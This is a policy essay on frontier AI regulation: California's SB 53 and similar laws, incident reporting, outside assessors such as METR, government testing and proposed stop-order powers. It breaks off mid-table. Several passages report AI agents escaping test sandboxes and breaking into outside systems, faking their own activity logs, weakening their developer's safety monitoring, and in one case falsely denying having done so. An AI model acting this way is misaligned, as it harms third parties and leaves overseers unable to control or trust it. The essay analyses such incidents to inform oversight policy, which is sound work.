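The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. Suppose a lab promises in its framework to monitor every internal hacking test live, and managers switch the monitoring off to meet a release date. That would break the law, whereas without a disclosure law the lab might only lose some trust if anybody found out. Lying to the public about having kept its rules would be a second violation. The lab's lawyers therefore have a reason to object before the monitoring is switched off, and a worried engineer is less likely to be arguing alone.

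But the labs choose their own promises. A framework must describe how the lab approaches ten topics, such as its danger thresholds and its use of outside assessors, but the law doesn't set the thresholds, name the tests or specify when a lab must stop. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston told Fortune. He founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that checks whether AI companies keep their word.

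A lab can reduce its legal risk by keeping its promises, but also by making fewer of them, wording them vaguely, or putting the more ambitious ones in a document separate from its compliance framework. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it rewrote the voluntary document and weakened its promise to pause. OpenAI has also had two documents since May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

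### SB 53, duty by duty

The California law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a framework. Smaller developers covered by the law must still report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for breaking it.

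Large developers must review their framework every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a model. The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside assessors took part. Release means making the model available to outsiders, so a lab doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally.

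Another duty partly fills that gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This duty is the most relevant to the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI mentioned the danger in its summaries before the break-in.

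A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion of damage.
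3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

Only the last can cover a near miss. The other three require that somebody has already suffered harm.

SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. FPF says it would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the first fine could have reached $100 million. An earlier example assumed that openly breaking a safety rule costs a lab $2 billion in lost trust. A $1 million fine would add 0.05% to that,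 so SB 53 has to work mainly through bad publicity and the prospect of a state investigation.

### The other laws

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
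| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's RAISE Act became much milder before it took effect. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*). New York now requires the same frameworks and release reports as California, and the two states define catastrophic risk identically (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).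 New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and is setting up an oversight office inside its financial regulator.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Particle News reports the law's deadline and fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have together created a national standard in practice, because developers will not build a separate model for each state. If so, labs will tend to plan around the shortest deadline and prepare to report incidents everywhere within 72 hours.

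The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, details these duties. Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies.

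The European fines are much larger. For a lab with annual revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3% is $600 million, which could exceed what the lab gains by releasing a model a few weeks early. The American fines could do that only if a court counted hundreds of violations.

### California's first year

The clearest change is that outsiders now have documents to compare. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI committed to rating each new model on a scale of one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's code singles out the same four, so OpenAI probably wrote the document to satisfy both governments.

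The Midas Project then looked for the ratings and concluded that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It may have rated the models privately, but the law requires release reports to summarise the assessments that a framework calls for. If the Midas Project is right, the largest possible fine is $3 million if each model counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing rating does.

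In February, the Midas Project had made a different complaint, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own rules required for models with high hacking ability (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. Vague wording helps a lab in such disputes because the lab wrote the rule and is the first to interpret it.

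Both complaints concern omissions that a careful reader can spot from outside the lab, but outsiders can't check in the same way whether a lab monitored its internal tests as promised. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this problem, arguing that enforcement would rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

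It is much harder to say what labs reported to the state. Labs and members of the public can file reports through a secure portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES must publish its first anonymised summary of them in 2027. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. If the first summary lists no incidents, readers will not know whether the labs were safe, the law's definition of an incident was too narrow, or nobody was looking for incidents.

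There is no public record of a fine under SB 53 yet. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation per defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A company's unlawful conduct can count as unfair competition, so a breach of SB 53 could still support that claim.

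The investigation before the lawsuit revealed incidents that SB 53 had not. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made 27 of these incidents public. Bonta needed subpoenas to get the larger number, and he complains that OpenAI still refuses to describe most of the incidents in detail. OpenAI may dispute how he counts them, and many may have been trivial. But the state learned of the undisclosed incidents only because a dramatic attack had already given it a reason to ask.

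By then OpenAI had asked California for a stronger law, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Ziosi also wants California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and expects them to become more frequent and more serious.

### Which incidents the laws would have caught

OpenAI's published cases are a good test of the reporting rules. By mid-October it had described 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The table shows how the rules would most likely apply to three of the best-known incidents and a pair of cases from October, assuming the New York and Illinois laws had already been in force.

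| Incident | California | New York and Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents hijack a German website, May | No | Probably not | Arguably |
| An agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal, June | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, July | No, according to the state | Probably not | Arguably |
| Agents weaken OpenAI's own monitoring, disclosed in October | Possibly | Possibly | Unclear |

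At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this is because SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Mission Local notes that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring.

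The remaining condition is a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official could reasonably say that a theft of test answers did not demonstrate such a risk. Another could point out that hundreds of agents had just coordinated an attack without their developer noticing. The developer makes this judgement first, and it has an obvious reason to conclude that it need not report.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the attack. It counted a model acting on its own, in ways no user had requested, as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that condition too, since it is similar to the one in the other bill. But SB 1047 did not require deception, and it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident.

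The shorter deadline could have mattered if California had required labs to report every escape from a test environment. If OpenAI's staff had recognised the 27 June alert as an escape, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the attack on Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. The warning would have helped only if someone at the state office had understood it and been able to act on it. Understanding it might have been hard, since OpenAI's own leaders had misunderstood what they were seeing.

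The EU's code comes closer to covering these events because its reporting requirement doesn't depend on injuries. Signatories commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that the model was involved. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its tests on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July, but it had already disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July. The German case is a better test of the code because it happened inside the EU in May and the public learned of it only in September, from Reuters.

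However, the AI Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. According to KQED, the models in the Hugging Face attack included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. A lab could argue that the reporting duty covers incidents involving released models but not unreleased ones, even though an unreleased model is likely to be more dangerous.

The American reporting laws require labs to report incidents to a state office, but none of them obviously requires a lab to warn the victim. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Its prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).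 Even if SB 53 had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to tell California, not Australia. Ordinary data-breach laws do not solve this, because they usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and it cannot report one it has not noticed.

Legislators could close this gap with a simple rule: when a lab finds out that a model has entered a system without permission, it must tell the system's owner within 72 hours. Applying the rule would require no judgement about catastrophic risk, and the owner would have a strong interest in checking what the lab says.

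The October cases come closest to SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two occasions when agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied having done so. Neither case occurred during a test of deception. OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" persistence but had no satisfying explanation. It had no duty to report either case if it decided that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased, and any report it did make is confidential.

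### The reason not to look

All of these deadlines start when the lab discovers or becomes aware of an incident. That is fair, since a lab can't report what it doesn't know, but it also means that a lab with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring internal tests costs a lab $10 million a year and prevents $40 million of damage to the lab itself, for a net gain of $30 million. Suppose a new law then requires the lab to report incidents, and monitoring finds 20 reportable incidents a year, each costing $3 million in legal fees and bad publicity. The reports cost $60 million, so the lab is $30 million worse off than if it didn't monitor. A lab that cared only about money would stop monitoring, and the incidents the law was meant to reveal would go undetected.

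One remedy is to make reports cheaper for the lab. At $500,000 each, the 20 reports cost $10 million, and monitoring is again worth $20 million a year. The other is to penalise labs for not monitoring. In this example the penalty would have to be just over $30 million a year, far more than California's $1 million. SB 53 punishes poor monitoring only if the lab promised better in its own framework. Its requirement to submit summaries of "any assessment" of risk from internal use has a similar weakness, because a lab can reduce what it has to submit by doing fewer assessments.

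Nobody has measured how often labs avoid looking for incidents. It is partly encouraging that OpenAI extended its monitoring after July and published cases that were already months old. But its rivals will have noticed that the state then quoted OpenAI's own count of incidents in a lawsuit against it. Bonta would answer that he sued over how OpenAI ran its tests and misled the public, and that a more forthcoming company might have fared better. Even so, a lawyer at another lab might now advise against keeping such a count.

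Published incidents are also an unreliable basis for comparing labs, because a ranking based on them would penalise the labs that searched hardest for problems. In July KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had had none. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards.

Aviation once faced this problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

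The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots and controllers to report near misses. Many did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
2. NASA's analysts may call for details. They then remove anything that identifies the person and return the identifying part of the form as a receipt.
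3. NASA issues alerts about urgent hazards and puts the anonymised report in a public database.
4. If the FAA later finds a violation, it will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided that they reported within ten days and did not break the rule deliberately. Accidents and crimes get no protection, nor do people who broke the rules in the previous five years.

The protection gives people a selfish reason to report, and NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The scheme supplements mandatory reporting, so airlines must still notify accident investigators immediately of crashes and certain serious incidents.

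SB 53 copies only part of this. It keeps reports confidential but doesn't bar the state from using them against the lab. The attorney general, who enforces the law, can see the reports and share them with other authorities. California could promise not to fine a lab over a near miss if the lab reports it promptly and fixes the cause, while punishing concealment much more heavily. The FAA has a similar programme for airlines, which can usually avoid a fine if they disclose a violation and correct its cause. A body with no power to punish could receive the reports, as NASA does for aviation, and warn the other labs within days.

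Anonymity would protect AI labs less well than it protects pilots. There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which lab a report described. The protection would therefore have to come mostly from the promise not to punish. Legislators would also need to limit that promise to cases in which no outsiders were harmed. Otherwise a lab could break into another company's systems and avoid punishment by reporting it.

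## What outside testing, audits and orders to stop can add

A duty to report incidents achieves little if nobody looks for them, and a lab has reasons not to look. Outside assessors, who are independent of the lab and test its models or check its safety claims, could do some of the looking. But assessors respond to incentives too. If the lab chooses and pays them, they know they may lose next year's contract over an unwelcome finding.

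### Auditors in Gujarat and inspectors in California

The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions and sent the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested whether auditors would be more honest on different terms. They took 473 factories and left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old system for two years. For the rest, they made four changes:

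1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so auditors could not win business by being lenient.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. The new terms made auditors 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over a limit. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

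Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully at the factories with the new terms. The experiment therefore comes unusually close to testing different terms on the same people, and the terms made a large difference. It cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the economists made them all at once.

Honest measurement also needs a regulator who will act on it. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen factories in Gujarat, but compliance improved only slightly. The regulator mostly punished extreme violations, and the extra inspections found few of them.

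In California, state employees inspect workplaces and can fine employers. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the study found no sign that they reduced jobs or sales. Catastrophes at AI labs, unlike workplace injuries, would be too rare for such a study to show whether inspections prevented them.

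### Boeing's own inspectors

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, took nearly the opposite approach to the 737 MAX. It let people employed and paid by Boeing check much of the design on its behalf. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for certifying the aircraft. Boeing also made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful during development without making sure the FAA's engineers understood the change. That software contributed to both of the aircraft's fatal crashes.

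In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the employees who did this checking said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The same system had produced very safe aircraft for decades, so delegation does not always fail, but it makes safety depend on individual employees' willingness to displease their employer. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to approve these employees individually and made it illegal for the company to interfere with them.

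### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is the leading outside assessor of AI labs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot early in 2026 that included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has since worked most closely with Anthropic, which publishes regular reports on the risks from its own models.

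In its 186-page August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating by arguing, roughly, that the models are probably not hiding powerful abilities, that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do great harm, that it is unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if Anthropic were wrong.

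Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion on 20 October, 97 days after the July date to which Anthropic's assessment applied. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, there is less reason for reassurance as models become more capable.

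METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so it could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but not whether the evidence was accurate or complete. The internal version was still useful because it contained examples, missing from the public version, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review but did neither. The publication of such a critical review is some evidence that METR does not simply please its hosts, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because outsiders might not hear about a review that a lab had vetoed.

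The arrangement has since changed. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions.

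A lab can still remove evidence from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable aim for anyone who fears a race, but a lab could give the same reason to hide something embarrassing. METR partly addressed this problem by listing the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word.

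The access matters because a lab's public statement can be accurate and still sound more reassuring than its private one. In one small example, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

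In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A second opinion is particularly useful on this question because a lab that decides for itself when it has crossed a threshold has a reason to decide late.

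### Whether the assessor changes anything

Outside review has led Anthropic to take steps it might not have taken on its own. In May, METR found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then prepared an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

Preparing material for an outside reviewer can lead a company to find problems itself. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of records containing a fourth break-in, from January, and that staff noticed the gap only while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other incidents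 as serious.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement is close to worthless, because METR has too few people, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and friends at the companies it examines. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to withdraw from an audit.

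The evidence so far doesn't support the word "worthless", since METR has published criticism that its friends must have disliked. But Gyges is right about authority. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, but control over access gives a lab much the same influence as paying a fee would. Assessors need access to do their work, the lab decides who gets it, and a lab that dislikes one assessor can invite another next time. OpenAI's dismissal of the employee who had been METR's contact, whatever the reason, may also make staff elsewhere more guarded with evaluators.

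AI labs have partly fixed one of the three problems addressed in the Gujarat experiment, since their assessors may not depend on them for money. But the labs still choose their assessors, and no independent body routinely repeats a sample of the assessors' work. Congress could require the labs to pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the assessors. American accounting already has something like the re-checks. Since the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, a public board has inspected samples of accountants' audits of listed companies. Random assignment would work less well in AI, because a lab would soon get to know every qualified assessor.

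### Testing by governments

A government that tests models with its own staff does not need a lab's money or goodwill, at least if the law gives it access. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks for that access but does not require it. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process:

1. A small group of national security officials devises classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations.
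2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass a secret threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".
3. Labs that take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.
4. The labs then release it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, before anyone else.

The order gives officials time to prepare for a model that is good at hacking. It does much less about other dangers, because its tests cover only cyber capabilities. It is also voluntary, so it cannot stop a lab that declines to take part. The Federation also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend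 on the Defense Department for money rather than on AI developers. This protects them better from a lab's influence than from the government's.

The Commerce Department has its own testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its findings.

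CAISI's independence is now in doubt as well. Two former officials said its staff had recently been told to answer informally to a White House office. The Information had earlier reported that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, though they are consistent with each other. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and the centre's silence makes it hard for outsiders to tell which is happening.

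Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open. On 4 August it published a report on worrying behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during the institute's hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice until it changed the policy. An outside tester can therefore cause the kind of accident it is looking for, and needs containment rules as strict as a lab's. But the institute published its own embarrassing mistake within months, which is a good sign because it will also have to report on other people's mistakes.

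### The federal bills

Several proposals in Congress would make outside checks compulsory. None had become law by early December 2026, and any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January will lapse.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main check on labs | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department tests models | Introduced in September 2025; sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
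| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Audits and transparency reports | Introduced in July 2026; revised in November |
| "Kill switch" bill | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | The Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Introduced in July 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican) and Don Beyer (Democrat) | Outside review, with an emergency power to stop models | Outline published in November 2026; bill text still to come |

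Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would go furthest in taking the choice of tester away from the labs. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers of the largest models to take part, handing over code, training data and model weights if the department asked. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would give each developer a formal report on its tests and advise Congress on permanent rules, but much of the testing would be classified, so the public might learn little. Developers would have to take part in the tests but not pass them, so a lab could receive an alarming report and still release the model.

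In September the two senators wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

The FRONTIER Act relies on audits and public reports. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on how labs contain their models after the Hugging Face break-in. Compulsory audits would go well beyond California's SB 53, which only requires labs to disclose whether they used outside assessors. But audits were also compulsory in Gujarat, and a federal mandate could produce many falsely reassuring reports if labs choose and pay their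 auditors.

Anthropic drafted its own variation on the bill, and the draft leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that the draft appeared to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz judges the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Whatever Anthropic intended, labs have an obvious interest in how easily the government can stop them.

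The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act would combine outside checks on AI labs with civil penalties and, in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' words, "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". Their outline, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also promises labs due process and would let states pass stricter laws. Maloy wants "an outside set of eyes" to check the labs' work. Much will depend on whether the final text lets labs choose who checks them.

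Lieu and Moran's bill covers emergencies rather than routine testing. It would require developers of the most powerful models to have a reliable way to shut them down, and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown, for example after a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a shutdown mechanism and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

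### Secrets, delay and the shortage of assessors

Labs worry that an outside assessor will leak their training methods to a rival or a hostile state. The risk grows with every person who has access, and no rule removes it entirely. But labs already share these secrets with many employees, who can leave for a competitor. To reduce the risk, an assessor can work on the lab's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, and accept limits on later jobs. It is harder to decide what the public may see. A sensible compromise would let labs redact trade secrets from published reviews but not from the regulator's copy.

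Testing also delays releases, and thirty days is a long wait for a lab whose rivals release new models every few months. No leading lab falls behind another if all of them must wait equally long, but under a voluntary order a lab that refuses gains a month. A foreign lab outside the scheme would gain time too. Officials could reduce the delay by testing while the lab runs its own tests, just as Gujarat's auditors measured smoke without closing factories.

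The shortage of people is more serious. In Anthropic's wider search, a first scan flagged 9.2 million records for closer review. If METR's six evaluators each read one record a minute for eight hours each working day, they would need nearly 13 years. Random sampling works well for a common fault like pollution, but not for rare events like the four known break-ins. If each break-in had been in a single record, a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 0.4% chance of containing any of them. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to read the flagged records. Outside assessors will need similar tools, and should avoid relying on the model they are assessing.

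The FAA saved money during a similar shortage by delegating work. In 2019 its acting head told senators that doing all of that work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. AI should be cheaper to cover because there are far fewer frontier labs than aircraft parts, but CAISI would struggle to compete for staff with its $10 million, since labs can offer its best people several times their salary.

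Inspectors do not have to examine every release if the penalties are large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a round of tests saves a lab $5 million and that inspectors thoroughly examine one release in ten. A lab that cared only about money would skip the tests unless the fine was above $50 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if inspectors thoroughly examined every release.

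### The power to stop a model

A shutdown order works only if officials know what to shut down. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until the attack was over, and its staff had let the tests continue after the alert in June. In both cases nobody understood the danger in time, and a kill switch does not solve that problem. An order to a developer also cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

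Officials might also abuse stop orders to punish a lab they dislike or to favour a competitor. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei lists a clash with the Department of War among the decisions that cost Anthropic commercially in the past year. The June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models show how blunt such an action can be. According to Roll Call, they came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, not only foreigners, until the Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month.

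That episode is also the best reply to the objection, because it shows that the government can already take a model off the market using a law written for another purpose. A statute could make this power safer by requiring written reasons based on an assessor's findings, ending each order after a few weeks unless a judge extends it, and letting the lab appeal quickly. Keeping the assessor outside the White House would also help, because findings that the president's staff can edit would do little to prevent a political order.

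Regulators may also fail to use a power they have. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came the following March, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the European Union had already done so. Officials had the authority to act sooner, but grounding the aircraft would have been an expensive decision that somebody had to defend, while letting it fly required no decision. A law could reverse that for AI by making a model's suspension automatic after certain findings, so that an official would have to formally approve keeping it running.

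## What liability and insurance can add

Stop orders and inspections work only if an official acts in time. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, lets anyone a lab has harmed take it to court without waiting for a regulator. If a lab expects to pay for everything its agents damage, that damage is no longer an externality, and even managers who care only about money will count it when they plan the next test.

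American law has several kinds of liability, which differ mainly in what the person suing must prove.

| | What the person suing must prove | What a court usually orders |
|---|---|---|
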